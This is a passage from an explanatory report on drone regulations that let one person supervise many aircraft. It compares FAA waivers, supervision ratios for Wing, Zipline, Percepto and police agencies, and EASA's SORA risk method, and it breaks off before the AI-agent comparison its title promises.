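# Drone rules on one person supervising many aircraft, and what they offer for the oversight of AI agent fleets

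## What does it mean for one person to supervise many drones?

In one-to-many drone operation, one person is responsible for several drones in flight at the same time. Software flies the drones while the person watches the whole group, usually from a control room, and steps in when something goes wrong. Home delivery is the best-known use. Companies have mostly needed individual permission for it, because the rules for small drones were originally based on having a separate pilot for each aircraft.

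Trevor Wischnewsky supervises drones over Dallas for Flytrex, a delivery company whose six-rotor drones carry parcels to homes and businesses within three miles. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review, he oversees up to ten at once when he is busiest. He follows the deliveries from an operations centre, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. He doesn't fly the drones, but Flytrex gives its pilots a weeks-long course so that they can take one over if necessary. Weather causes most of the trouble, and he once brought a drone back safely when the wind suddenly picked up a few seconds after takeoff.

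Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Alphabet, runs its flights in much the same way. According to Blanks in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, the navigation system plans each route, the aircraft flies it, and the system checks its own health, flags faults and responds to contingencies. No flight needs manual control, and Wing's pilots have no joystick or live camera feed. They monitor the missions, the weather, other air traffic and the state of the system, and they respond to alerts. If a drone needs physical handling, for instance because it is sitting badly on its charging pad, someone stationed nearby drives out to it. DroneDJ, a trade news site, describes a Wing pilot's day as a round of checks before the shops open, followed by what is mostly a "watch-and-verify job".

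Wing has an obvious interest in making the work sound calm, but the accounts from Flytrex and from Zipline, a competitor of Wing, are similar. Zipline's remote pilots monitor the aircraft and the weather, and can override a flight path if a storm or an unexpected aircraft appears.

### One pilot for one aircraft

In crewed aviation, nobody had to work out how many aircraft one pilot could command, because the pilot in command sits in the aircraft and can't be in two at once. An airliner usually has two pilots, but only one is the pilot in command, the person with final authority over the flight.

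Drones removed the physical obstacle, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, replaced it with a legal one. Its main rule for small drones, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers aircraft under 55 pounds. The US has nearly half a million certified remote pilots, according to *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026). Every flight under Part 107 must have a remote pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight without being on board. FAA guidance reprinted by the law firm Rupprecht Law describes this person's responsibility and authority as "just like" those of a pilot in command of a crewed aircraft.

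The one-to-one assumption is in section 107.35 of the rule (14 CFR 107.35). Under eCFR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), nobody may "manipulate flight controls or act as a remote pilot in command or visual observer" for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". A visual observer is a person on the ground who watches the sky for other aircraft and warns the pilot.

The rule covers more than steering. Somebody who never touches a control still breaks it by being responsible for two drones in the air at the same time, or by keeping lookout for two. Under the FAA's guidance, automation does not allow anyone to operate more than one small drone at a time, so a person with five drones on autopilot can't claim to be operating none of them.

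The restriction made sense for the drones of 2016, given the duties that Part 107 attaches to a flight. Someone has to know the drone's position, orientation, altitude and direction of travel, while also scanning the sky around it and making sure it endangers nobody below. A person doing all of this by eye while flying manually has little attention left for a second drone. The argument for the restriction weakens once software takes over most of these tasks, but it is hard to say by how much.

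So far the FAA has dealt with that operator by operator, through waivers and exemptions. Both are permissions for a named operator to depart from a rule on stated conditions. A waiver sets aside particular sections of Part 107 and leaves the rest in force. An operator with an exemption can fly outside Part 107 altogether, under whatever terms the exemption contains. (Air carrier operations are outside Part 107 in any case.)

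The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Flytrex, for example, waives section 107.35 from August 2026 to October 2028, subject to 25 special provisions. Flytrex cannot transfer the waiver, and the FAA can cancel it at any time. It lets one pilot operate up to six drones, but only in places closed to everyone not taking part in the operation. So it cannot be the approval that lets Wischnewsky watch ten drones deliver to people's homes.

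### Why the drones have to fly out of sight

Even if a company gets section 107.35 waived, Part 107 still requires the pilot to be able to see the drone. Flight in which the remote pilot cannot see the drone with the naked eye is called beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and it needs a separate approval.

Under the ordinary rule, posting observers further out doesn't extend a drone's range. An observer may do the watching, but section 107.31 requires that the pilot still be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight, without binoculars or a camera. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the requirement more loosely, as unbroken visual contact by a pilot or by a network of observers. Section 107.35 also limits observers to one aircraft each, so a company relying on them would need ten observers for ten drones.

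Even if the FAA relaxed both of those limits and required only that someone watch the sky, a company would still need many observers. The Flytrex waiver requires enough of them to continuously watch at least two miles of airspace around a flying drone. If the delivery area has a three-mile radius, a drone at its edge requires observers to watch the sky out to five miles from the base, and a circle of that radius contains about 79 square miles. A company that staffed all of it would probably spend as much on observers as it saved on pilots.

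One pilot can still be allowed to fly many drones in a small space. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) for Wing waived only section 107.35, and it allowed one pilot to fly up to 50 drones by day, with at least one observer, over restricted or thinly populated ground. But the sight requirement prevents the pilot from spreading the drones out, as a delivery service has to do. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* argues that the company could not station operators at the hundreds or thousands of places its newer drones could leave from, which are docks on the walls of ordinary buildings. By 2026, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*, Zipline was running all its US flights from two centres. It still depended on limited approvals and waivers to fly beyond its pilots' sight. The FAA has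 proposed a new rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine.

Once a drone is out of sight, the pilot can't watch for other aircraft near it, so sensors, software and procedures have to notice them and keep the drone away. This is called detect and avoid. Part 107 says a drone must give way to every other aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of one "unless well clear", but it doesn't specify a distance. A pilot watching the sky can judge what counts as well clear, but detect and avoid software needs it defined as a measurable horizontal and vertical distance.

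The pilot also depends completely on the radio or data connection that carries commands to the drone. Losing this connection is called lost link. A pilot whose drone is overhead can still see what it does after the link fails, but a pilot in another state knows only that the signals have stopped. The drone therefore needs advance instructions for what to do by itself, such as returning home, holding its position or descending. A common safeguard is a geofence, a software boundary that the drone may not cross. In the Flytrex waiver, the geofence follows the edge of the approved site and includes a ceiling, and a drone returning home automatically must stay inside it.

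### Counting the aircraft

In a supervision ratio of 1:N, N is the number of aircraft in flight that one person is responsible for at once. Wischnewsky's ratio is 1:10 during the busiest periods. Drones on their chargers don't count, so a company with hundreds of aircraft may have a low ratio.

In an m:N operation, a team of m people is jointly responsible for N aircraft and passes them from one person to another. A control room with five people and a hundred drones in the air is running a single 5:100 operation if a drone can move to whoever is free, but five separate 1:20 operations if each person keeps the same twenty throughout. Both arrangements average twenty drones per person, but they can go wrong in different ways. In the shared operation, somebody has to make sure that each drone has exactly one responsible person at every moment, including during handover.

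A fleet cap limits how many aircraft an organisation may operate, however many people supervise them. It is easily confused with a ratio, which limits how many aircraft each person may supervise. A company held to a ratio of 1:20 can add drones by hiring more pilots. A company capped at 100 drones can't, but the cap alone would not stop it from putting one person in charge of all 100.

### Steering, approving and watching for exceptions

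"Responsible for ten drones" could describe very different working days, depending on what the person actually does.

A person steering a drone decides its movements from moment to moment. Part 107 separates steering from command by letting an uncertified person work the controls if a remote pilot in command supervises directly and can take over immediately. Steering takes up a person's full attention, so one person can steer only about one drone at a time.

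Approving means that the machine proposes an action and waits for a person's consent. Much of the approval in drone operations happens before take-off. Under Wing's 2023 waiver, the pilot had to ensure that routes were planned in advance and kept apart, and the aircraft then followed them automatically. Approval in the air is harder because, while the drone waits for an answer, its battery drains and any aircraft it has to avoid keeps approaching.

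Watching for exceptions means that the machine acts without waiting for approval and the person intervenes only when something looks wrong. The Wing and Flytrex pilots mostly work this way, and this is what "supervising" means from here on. Intervening is often closer to pressing a button than to piloting. For example, Wing's waiver required a "land now" capability for each aircraft.

The distinction matters because a supervisor's workload grows much faster with each added drone if they must approve every flight. In an invented example, each drone makes four flights an hour and a person needs thirty seconds to approve each one. Each drone then takes two minutes of the person's time per hour, so thirty drones fill the entire hour. If the drones instead fly without asking, and one flight in a hundred needs five minutes of help, the same thirty drones make 120 flights an hour and take about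 six minutes of the supervisor's time. At that rate, one supervisor could manage hundreds of drones.

The weak point is the averaging. Weather, the hazard that Wischnewsky meets most often, tends to affect several drones at once. Six minutes of work is easy when spread over an hour, but six drones that all need help in the same minute may be more than anyone can handle. The arithmetic also doesn't account for whether a person who has had nothing to do for fifty minutes will notice the alert.

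### The authorities and their three questions

Four aviation authorities matter most here. The FAA regulates civil aviation in the United States, from airlines to small drones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, including those for drones. The European Commission adopts these rules, and national authorities largely apply them. Transport Canada regulates civil aviation in Canada, including who may fly drones and on what terms. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (CAA New Zealand) does the equivalent work in New Zealand, including certifying operators whose drone flights fall outside the standard rules.

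Regulators can also choose between approving each flight plan and supervising the company that flies the drones. Manna, an Irish delivery company, says that its drones fly autonomously while ground operators oversee them. The Irish Aviation Authority gave Manna an EU certificate after examining its safety procedures and watching supervised trials. According to The Irish Times' *Trailblazer Manna faces challenges in battle for drone delivery dominance* (2026), the certificate lets Manna fly within set limits without prior approval of its flight plans, even in the controlled airspace over Dublin.

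Whatever its approach, an authority has to decide how many aircraft one person may supervise, what information the system must give that person, and what the aircraft must do automatically. The Flytrex waiver allows one pilot to supervise up to six drones. The pilot's station must display each drone's position, height, speed, battery condition and link strength, among other things, and alert the pilot when a drone loses its link or leaves the geofence. Each drone must carry out set emergency actions automatically. It must also have an independent flight termination system, which brings it down safely inside the permitted area if the command system fails.

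The three answers are related. A drone that can handle a lost link on its own needs urgent attention less often, so one person can supervise more of them. The number therefore depends on the particular system at least as much as on the supervisor. The FAA's waiver reflects this by allowing six drones per pilot only for the make and model of drone, and the fleet software, that Flytrex described in its application. The company has to ask again if it wants the same pilot to supervise six drones of another model.

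## How many drones do US approvals let one person supervise?

The FAA has let one pilot supervise up to four police drones, thirty inspection drones or a hundred of Wing's drones. It doesn't use a formula to set these limits. An operator requests a number in its application and argues that its drones, sites and procedures make that number safe, and the FAA decides whether to accept the argument.

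It has worked this way since Part 107 took effect in August 2016. According to Next TV's *Intel Opens Some Cover for Drone Operators*, the FAA granted more than 70 waivers when the rule came in, mostly for flying at night. One let the chipmaker Intel have a single pilot fly several drones in a light show. Light shows are a fairly easy case compared with deliveries, inspections and police work, because the drones follow a choreographed pattern and the organiser can keep people out from underneath.

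### What an applicant has to show

The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) contains twelve questions for anyone who wants section 107.35 waived. For example, the applicant must explain how the system stops the drones from hitting each other, how the pilot will avoid other aircraft, and how the pilot will stop every drone at once if a hazard appears. Other questions cover what the pilot will do when one drone fails or several fail together. But none of the twelve questions is about measuring how many drones a person can keep track of, and the document gives no way to convert good answers into a number.

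The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information* also explains how evaluators judge the answers. According to the document, the agency evaluates a drone and its software only during type certification, the process by which it examines and approves an aircraft design. Most drones flown under Part 107 have no type certificate, so the applicant has to base the case for safety on a site closed to outsiders, drones that wouldn't injure anyone, or enough empty ground around the flight. One rule of thumb is a buffer at least as wide as the flight is high, so a drone at 400 feet stays at least 400 feet horizontally from anyone uninvolved. Fast drones, and fixed-wing drones that glide a long way after a failure, may need more.

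If nobody is below and no other aircraft are nearby, a failed drone harms nobody, so it hardly matters whether the pilot was supervising five drones or fifty. A waiver for a large number of drones may therefore be weak evidence of how many one person can handle.

The evaluation document is undated, but it describes the rules allowing flight at night and over people as recent, so it dates from around 2021. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* give automation more weight. Under them, the agency may let one pilot fly several drones "when automation and monitoring systems mitigate risk and ensure safety". It is hard to see how the FAA could give much credit for automation without evaluating the software in some way, and neither document resolves this.

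### Wing's hundred drones

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), number 107W-2025-01254, lets one Wing pilot operate up to 100 drones at once. The drones may fly out of the pilot's sight and over people and moving vehicles. The waiver runs from September 2025 to September 2029 and replaces five earlier ones.

Wing must post enough visual observers to continuously watch at least two miles of airspace around every drone in flight. If the pilot loses two-way contact with any observer, the operation must stop as soon as it safely can. The waiver frees both pilots and observers from the one-drone limit, so one observer can watch the airspace for many drones if they stay close together, but Wing needs more observers when the drones spread out.

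The effect on staffing can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes four observers to cover one site. A hundred drones over a single site would then need five people including the pilot, or one person for every twenty drones. The same hundred drones spread over ten sites would need forty-one people, or one for every two or three drones. The legal ratio is 1:100 in both cases. (The real crew size isn't in the certificate, which just requires the crew that Wing specified in its application.)

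Wing also faces limits on where it can fly. It has to keep an index of its sites, with a flight plan, a collision-avoidance plan, a communications check and a ground-risk assessment for each. It must send the final version to the FAA before flying in a new area. The FAA may review the supporting documents and request changes, but the person at Wing who is responsible for the waiver approves the site, so adding a site is easier than obtaining a new waiver. At any site, the drones may not fly over open-air crowds or linger over bystanders or moving vehicles, even while delivering a parcel.

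The most important restriction for a delivery company is that Wing's drones may not carry other people's property for compensation or hire on flights beyond the pilot's sight. This condition comes from Part 107 itself, which, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, does not allow the FAA to waive the line-of-sight rule to let anyone carry goods for pay.

Companies that deliver for pay beyond the pilot's sight therefore need approval under other rules, mainly Part 135, which covers charter airlines and other small air carriers. Many of the FAA's rules assume a crewed aircraft, and according to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2026), the agency must grant relief from them before drones can fly. Each carrier's conditions are in its exemptions and its operations specifications, the FAA document that sets out what the carrier may do. Zoldi, in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, reports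 that the FAA has approved one-to-many flying for some delivery operations, but doesn't give a ratio. The Part 107 waivers don't show the ratios for paid deliveries by Wing, Zipline or Amazon, so Wing's may not be 1:100.

### Different numbers for the same company

In Wing's other waivers, the limit varies widely with the type of flight. One waiver, valid until December 2028, lets a pilot operate up to five drones at speeds of up to 150 mph. These flights must take place by day, over closed ground, with observers and with the pilot on site. The drones may exceed the usual limit of 100 mph only in a straight line. At ordinary speeds, an FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed fifty drones per pilot between May and August 2025, within sight and over closed ground. Each drone had to fly to set waypoints and hold there until someone confirmed its position by eye.

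One pilot may supervise twenty times as many drones in Wing's hundred-drone operation as in its operation with fast drones. Supervising skill doesn't explain the difference, since the same person could do both jobs.

The FAA's limits for Zipline also vary, from six to 35 drones per pilot across three waivers. A *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) lets one pilot operate up to 35 drones below 400 feet, with observers and a working detect-and-avoid system. Another *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) sets the limit at ten but lets the drones climb to 699 feet at one site and 2,600 feet at another. Those flights need closed ground and a pilot on site. Neither waiver allows paid carriage. For deliveries, Zipline had a *Certificate of Waiver* (2022) that ran until November 30, 2026. It allowed six drones per pilot, including over people and vehicles, but did not waive the line-of-sight rule.

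Speed may not explain why Wing's limit was 95 drones lower, nor altitude why Zipline's was 25 lower, because the operations differ in several ways at once. A low limit may also only mean that the company asked for a low one. Zipline's six-drone limit, for instance, follows its own application, and a company planning to test five fast drones has little reason to make the case for fifty. The FAA may be willing to accept much higher limits than those in the waivers.

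### Inspection, security and police drones

Percepto makes drones that inspect industrial sites from docking stations. Its FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows each pilot to fly up to 30 drones at once, out of sight and no higher than 200 feet, until the end of 2028. Unlike Wing's waiver, it doesn't require observers to watch two miles of sky around each drone, so for a company trying to save on staff, it could easily be more useful than Wing's limit of 100 drones. Percepto must monitor a receiver for ADS-B, the system by which many aircraft broadcast their position, and fly only at sites that meet the criteria in its application. It must also send the waiver to helicopter operators, crop-spraying companies and others who regularly fly nearby.

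Percepto also has an FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) that runs from November 2025 to April 2027 and permits flight over people and vehicles. It lets the pilot operate as many drones as Percepto's application specifies, but does not state the number.

Security companies have obtained approvals for fewer drones per pilot. Sunflower Labs (2026), whose drones patrol private property, announced in May that the FAA would let one pilot operate six at once. According to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, this is enough for at least 18 installed systems per pilot, because each drone can fly up to eight hours a day. Eighteen drones flying eight hours each make 144 hours of flight a day, the same as six drones flying around the clock, so the flights would have to be perfectly spread out. If a storm set off alarms at all 18 properties, twelve drones would have to wait. The pilot's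 post would also need staffing around the clock, so "per pilot" means per pilot on duty.

Titan Protection, a security company in Kansas City, has FAA approval to operate up to four drones per pilot across several states, according to DroneLife's *Titan Protection Receives FAA Approval for One-to-Many Drone Operations* (2026). The flights have a basic ceiling of 100 feet above the ground, according to Mammoth Times (2026).

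Four is also the usual number for police drones. Player and Stoltz (2026), who work for the drone maker Skydio, describe the approvals for its drones in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. The Las Vegas police received permission for four drones per pilot in September 2025, and the New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. In March, the FAA opened a streamlined process and approved twelve more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police. The drones typically stay below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, and the pilot uses ADS-B to avoid those that do. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) notes that the announcement did not include each waiver's specific conditions.

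Even four drones at once may be more than a police force usually needs. The Las Vegas programme, which had 13 rooftop launch sites by September, made over 10,000 flights in 2025, or about 27 a day, according to DroneXL. If each flight lasted half an hour, an average of less than one drone would be in the air. The waiver helps when emergency calls overlap, or when a charged drone has to replace one with a low battery.

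The table sets the approvals side by side, with the Flytrex waiver for comparison.

| Operator | Date | Drones per pilot | Place of flight | Who watches for other aircraft | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Sept 2025–Sept 2029 | 100 | Indexed sites, up to 400 ft, out of sight | Observers covering two miles around each drone | No paid carriage out of sight; no crowds |
| Wing | May–Aug 2025 | 50 | Closed ground, within sight | Crew on site, with an ADS-B receiver | 200 ft ceiling, or 400 ft with advance notice |
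| Wing | Dec 2024–Dec 2028 | 5 | Closed ground, uncontrolled airspace | Pilot on site and observers | Up to 150 mph in straight flight; daylight only |
| Zipline | March 2024–Jan 2028 | 35 | Sites in the application, up to 400 ft, out of sight | Observers and a detect-and-avoid system | No paid carriage |
| Zipline | Nov 2025–July 2027 | 10 | Two closed sites, up to 699 ft and 2,600 ft | Observers, with an ADS-B receiver | Pilot on site; no paid carriage |
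| Zipline | Nov 2022–Nov 2026 | 6 | Within sight, including over people | Observers | No sustained flight over people or vehicles |
| Flytrex | Aug 2026–Oct 2028 | 6 | Closed ground | Observers | One model of drone and its fleet software |
| Percepto | May 2025–Dec 2028 | 30 | Eligible sites, up to 200 ft, out of sight | Pilot monitoring ADS-B; other measures in the application | Specified drone and dock |
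| Percepto | Nov 2025–April 2027 | Only in the application | Controlled-access sites, out of sight | ADS-B and detect-and-avoid measures in the application | Flight over people allowed; no paid carriage |
| Police and a utility, with Skydio drones | Approved Sept 2025–March 2026 | 4 | Typically below 200 ft or near a structure | Pilot monitoring ADS-B | Automatic return after a lost link or low battery |
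| Sunflower Labs | Announced May 2026 | 6 | Private property | No details in Design Development Today | No details in Design Development Today |

### What moves the number

The FAA's guidance emphasizes ground risk, but the approved numbers of drones don't clearly reflect it. Wing's hundred drones may fly over people, while its five fast drones may not. If ground risk alone set the limits, an operation over closed ground would be allowed more drones than one over the public. The larger operation is probably allowed more because Wing reduces the danger in other ways, such as choosing routes that avoid people and fitting every drone with a separate flight termination system. The five fast drones would also hit the ground much harder.

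Airspace has a clearer effect, though mostly on who has to be present. Percepto and the police agencies don't need a ring of observers because their drones stay where few crewed aircraft fly. Wing and Zipline fly higher and need people to watch the sky. When Zipline flies higher still, its pilot may supervise fewer drones and has to be at the site.

Automation determines how much attention each drone takes. John Meehan of the FAA, speaking on the panel that Zoldi describes, said that the agency typically limits police ratios to about one to four, depending on automation, human factors and the complexity of the mission. An applicant has to show that going from one drone to three doesn't raise the probability of a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground. (Presumably this means the probability per flight, since three drones have more chances to hit something than one.)

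Police pilots have more to do than delivery pilots. Wing's pilots have no live camera feed, whereas a police pilot often watches video of an emergency and can take manual control with one click. In the uses Player and Stoltz describe, the pilot concentrates on one scene while the software flies another drone out or home. So a police pilot with four drones in the air may be watching only one closely.

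The number also depends on whether the pilot must act when another aircraft approaches. Under Wing's waiver, the observer warns the pilot, who must be able to move the drone in time to give way. The FAA's evaluation guidance puts the average speed of aircraft below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace at about 120 knots. At that speed, an aircraft two miles away could reach the drones in about 52 seconds. If the pilot needed five seconds to redirect each drone, they could move about ten in that time, even if the observer's warning were instant. Moving a hundred drones would take more than eight minutes.

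An operator can get around this with a command that moves every drone at once. Skydio's software lets the pilot pause the whole group, make it descend, or send it back to land with a single click. If the drones avoid other aircraft by themselves, the pilot's speed matters even less. But a group command works well only if the same manoeuvre is safe for every drone, which becomes less likely as they spread out.

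### The costs of deciding case by case

Case-by-case approval has the advantage of letting the FAA fit the number of drones per person to the system. Meehan said there would be no universal template because manufacturers' automation and controls differ so much. The FAA can also require observers where the detection equipment is unproven. A national limit would probably have to be low enough for the worst system, or it would be too high for some operators.

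Waivers involve a lot of paperwork. A company needs specific permission to combine the speed allowed by one waiver with the number of drones allowed by another. Police approvals suggest how much time standard conditions can save. According to a later report by DroneXL (2026), the FAA granted 976 waivers for police-style drone programmes in the seven years to April 2025, or about twelve a month. It then approved more than 1,000 agencies in ten months, or about a hundred a month. These approvals were for flying drones out of sight, not for flying several per pilot, but the multi-drone process of March 2026 builds on them. Four drones per pilot is starting to look like a standard ratio for police, despite what Meehan said about templates.

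The approvals are hard to compare, even with all the certificates. The FAA's public list of police waivers gives the agency, the dates and the regulations waived, but not the number of drones. Where a certificate does give a number, the conditions needed to interpret it are often in the application, which is legally part of the waiver but isn't included in the certificates the FAA publishes. The FAA warns applicants that it may disclose the documents they submit, so applications aren't necessarily secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the names and dates behind DroneXL's police figures through a freedom of information request.

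Some of Wing's conditions are hard to reconcile without seeing its application. At its test sites, the drones may fly in zero visibility, yet observers must continuously watch two miles of airspace around each one. Wing presumably explained to the FAA how observers can do that in fog, but the certificate doesn't include the explanation.

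## How do Europe and other authorities set the number?

In Europe, an operator proposes how many drones each pilot will supervise, and the national aviation authority accepts or rejects the proposal. This resembles a US waiver, except that European operators usually make their case with a standard method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which they use to work out how much evidence of safety an operation needs. SORA doesn't determine how many drones a pilot can supervise, and its main calculation gives the same result for one drone as for fifty.

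The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national regulators, developed SORA. EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025, with some changes. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), operators and national authorities had applied the earlier version for nearly four years and wanted clearer wording and simpler procedures. SORA covers the "specific" category, the middle of Europe's three, between "open" for simple, low-risk flights and "certified" for flights carrying people. Operators may use another method if they can show that it satisfies the EU regulation.

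### From a delivery route to an assurance level

A hypothetical company delivers parcels over a suburb using drones that are 2.5 metres across and have a top speed of 30 metres per second. Under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), it would go through ten steps.

It first describes the operation, including the area, the heights and what the drones do when something goes wrong. It then surrounds the planned flight area with a contingency volume, where a straying drone still has room to recover. It surrounds that volume with a ground risk buffer, where an out-of-control drone should come down.

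In the second step, the company scores the risk to people on the ground from 1 to 10, before counting any protective measures. The score depends on the drone's size, its top speed, and the highest population density below it. This drone scores 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, and would score 1 over ground closed to outsiders.

The third step gives credit for protective measures, and each point off the score stands for roughly a 90% cut in risk. Assume that the company gets one point because most people below are inside buildings that the drone couldn't break into, and another for a parachute. The final ground score is then 4. (Above 7, an operation falls outside SORA.)

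The next three steps deal with crewed aircraft. The company puts its airspace in one of four classes, from a, where a drone is likely to meet almost no crewed aircraft, to d, where it is likely to meet many. The company may lower the class by restricting where and when it flies. It then needs detect-and-avoid measures that match the resulting class. In this example, the class is b, where an encounter is unlikely but possible.

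The seventh step combines the ground score and the air class into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must make loss of control rarer and provide stronger evidence.

| Air class | Ground score 2 or less | Ground score 3 | Ground score 4 | Ground score 5 | Ground score 6 | Ground score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
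| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The delivery company gets level III. Without the parachute, it would have got level IV, which requires EASA itself to verify the drone's design.

The number of drones doesn't enter this calculation anywhere. Fifty drones over the suburb get level III just as one does, whether they have fifty pilots or a single supervisor. (A special rule for drones of 250 grams or less does refer to "a single" aircraft.)

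The eighth step covers drones that leave their permitted volume of airspace. The company looks at the population within three minutes' flight at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres here. Because there are no huge crowds nearby, the lowest of three containment standards is enough. One way to meet it is to show that a drone will leave its volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If a drone does leave, the company must end the flight immediately.

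### What level III requires of the crew

The supervisor becomes relevant in the ninth step. EASA lists 17 operational safety objectives, which an operator must meet at low, medium or high robustness depending on the assigned level. Robustness depends on how well a measure reduces risk and how good the evidence for it is, and the overall rating is the lower of the two. A declaration is usually enough for low robustness, but for high robustness the authority or a body it appoints checks the evidence before the flights begin. In the tenth step, the operator assembles all of this into a portfolio for the authority.

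At level III, the strictest crew-related objective covers operating procedures. The company must prove through flight tests, simulation or another accepted means that its contingency and emergency procedures work, and the authority validates the results. The objectives on crew training, coordination and fitness for duty are the next strictest, at medium robustness. The company needs a training syllabus that includes teamwork, and must set and log duty and rest times.

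The objectives on human error and on the pilot's displays apply only at low robustness. Displays and controls must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors. The drone's designer can evaluate this by inspection or analysis at level III, but has to use demonstrations or simulations from level IV. Until level VI, EASA does not expect the evaluation to check that the crew's workload stays acceptable in normal and emergency situations.

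That is a strange place for the workload check if one person will supervise ten drones. At level III, the designer could meet the display objective without ever testing a pilot with ten drones in trouble. The tests of emergency procedures may fill part of the gap, provided the authority requires all ten drones to be in the air. EASA also mentions the Bedford Workload Scale, a simple way to rate a pilot's workload, as suitable for assessing procedures.

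One objective becomes easier to satisfy as automation increases. From level III, the flight software has to stop a pilot's mistaken command from pushing the drone beyond its safe speed or structural limits. This objective no longer applies if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the control loop, which is reasonable because such a pilot can't make that kind of mistake. Someone supervising ten drones is more likely to miss something. The general objectives on error recovery and displays cover that mistake, and both are at low robustness here.

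### Multiple simultaneous operations

EASA calls one-to-many flight "multiple simultaneous UAS operations" (UAS means unmanned aircraft system) and defines it as the operation of several drones under common, centralised flight management. The drones may fly relative to each other, as in a light show, or independently, as in a delivery fleet.

SORA applies to drones that fly independently as well as those that fly relative to each other, but EASA adds advice only for the latter. It recommends that their operators examine "common mode failures", in which one fault affects many drones, and adapt SORA in consultation with the authority. EASA makes no matching recommendation for independent drones, even though a bad software update could disable a delivery fleet as easily as a light show.

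EASA also leaves collisions between two drones to a future revision. For now, it expects operators with many drones in the air to have "a deconfliction strategy for their own UA" (unmanned aircraft). It removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements, explaining that they weren't proportionate enough, but it still stresses the need for a vulnerability assessment, particularly above level III. The suburban delivery company is just below that threshold, although an intruder in its central control system might reach every drone at once.

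On the application form, the operator enters the ratio of pilots to drones, such as 1:5 for one pilot with five drones or 3:10 for a team of three with ten. The authority's permit has a box for the same ratio. The operator may enter more than one drone per pilot only if the designer's flight manual says that the drone's automation allows it, and may not exceed the manual's limit. A team must also have clear procedures for deciding who is the pilot in command in each phase of flight.

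So the drone's designer sets the limit. Regulators check the designer's work more closely at higher levels. Up to level III, according to EASA, national authorities rely mostly on declarations for the design-related objectives. At level IV, EASA must issue a design verification report, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate.

### One death per million flight hours

SORA's safety targets protect people not involved in the operation. EASA says the targets should keep the risk from drones no greater than the risk from crewed aviation. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart (mostly uncontrolled airspace), and fewer than one per billion flight hours where air traffic services keep them apart (mostly controlled airspace).

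These are rates, so the permitted harm grows with the fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 drones and each flies 1,000 hours a year, or a little under three hours a day. The fleet then flies a million hours a year. If it operates exactly at the limit, the expected number of deaths on the ground is

1,000,000 hours × 1 death per 1,000,000 hours = 1 death a year.

If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63%. The same fleet could expect one mid-air collision every ten years in uncontrolled airspace, or every thousand years in controlled airspace. With 10,000 drones, the company could expect ten deaths a year without exceeding the target.

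This isn't necessarily a mistake. Airlines also have more accidents when they fly more, other things being equal. A stricter rate for large fleets would be easy to get around, since ten companies with 1,000 drones each would cause as many deaths as one company with 10,000. EASA also describes SORA's assumptions as conservative, so the real rate should be lower. Still, a city can't limit the number of deaths in its streets with this target alone. It would also need something like a fleet cap or a limit on total flights.

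A rate per flight hour also doesn't show how often a supervisor will see a failure, which depends on how many drones are in the air. EASA's *Guidelines for UAS operations in the open and specific category* (2025) put the failure rate of a level II drone at around one per 100 flight hours, citing a draft annex to SORA. At that rate, a pilot with one such drone in the air would see a failure about once every 100 hours of work, a pilot with ten would see one about every ten hours, and a pilot with thirty about every three hours and twenty minutes.

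The numbers are better at level III, where EASA accepts 3,000 hours of test flights without a failure as evidence for several objectives. This is based on the statistical rule of three: after *n* hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. For 3,000 hours, the limit is one failure per 1,000 flight hours, or one per 100 hours of work for someone supervising ten drones. This does not include smaller problems that a routine procedure can fix.

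A fleet of a hundred drones could collect such evidence by flying each one for 30 hours. But EASA requires the test flights to follow the procedures and crew training of the real operation, so hours flown with one pilot per drone presumably shouldn't count as evidence for one pilot supervising ten. In EASA's own example, an operator with 3,000 clean hours moves from areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre to areas with up to 5,000. EASA doesn't give a similar example for moving from five drones per pilot to ten.

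### The ratios regulators reported

In July 2025, regulators from several countries compared approaches at a meeting of the m:N Working Group, a NASA-led group of officials, companies and researchers. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) records what they said. Its figures are panellists' remarks rather than statistics, so they give only a rough picture.

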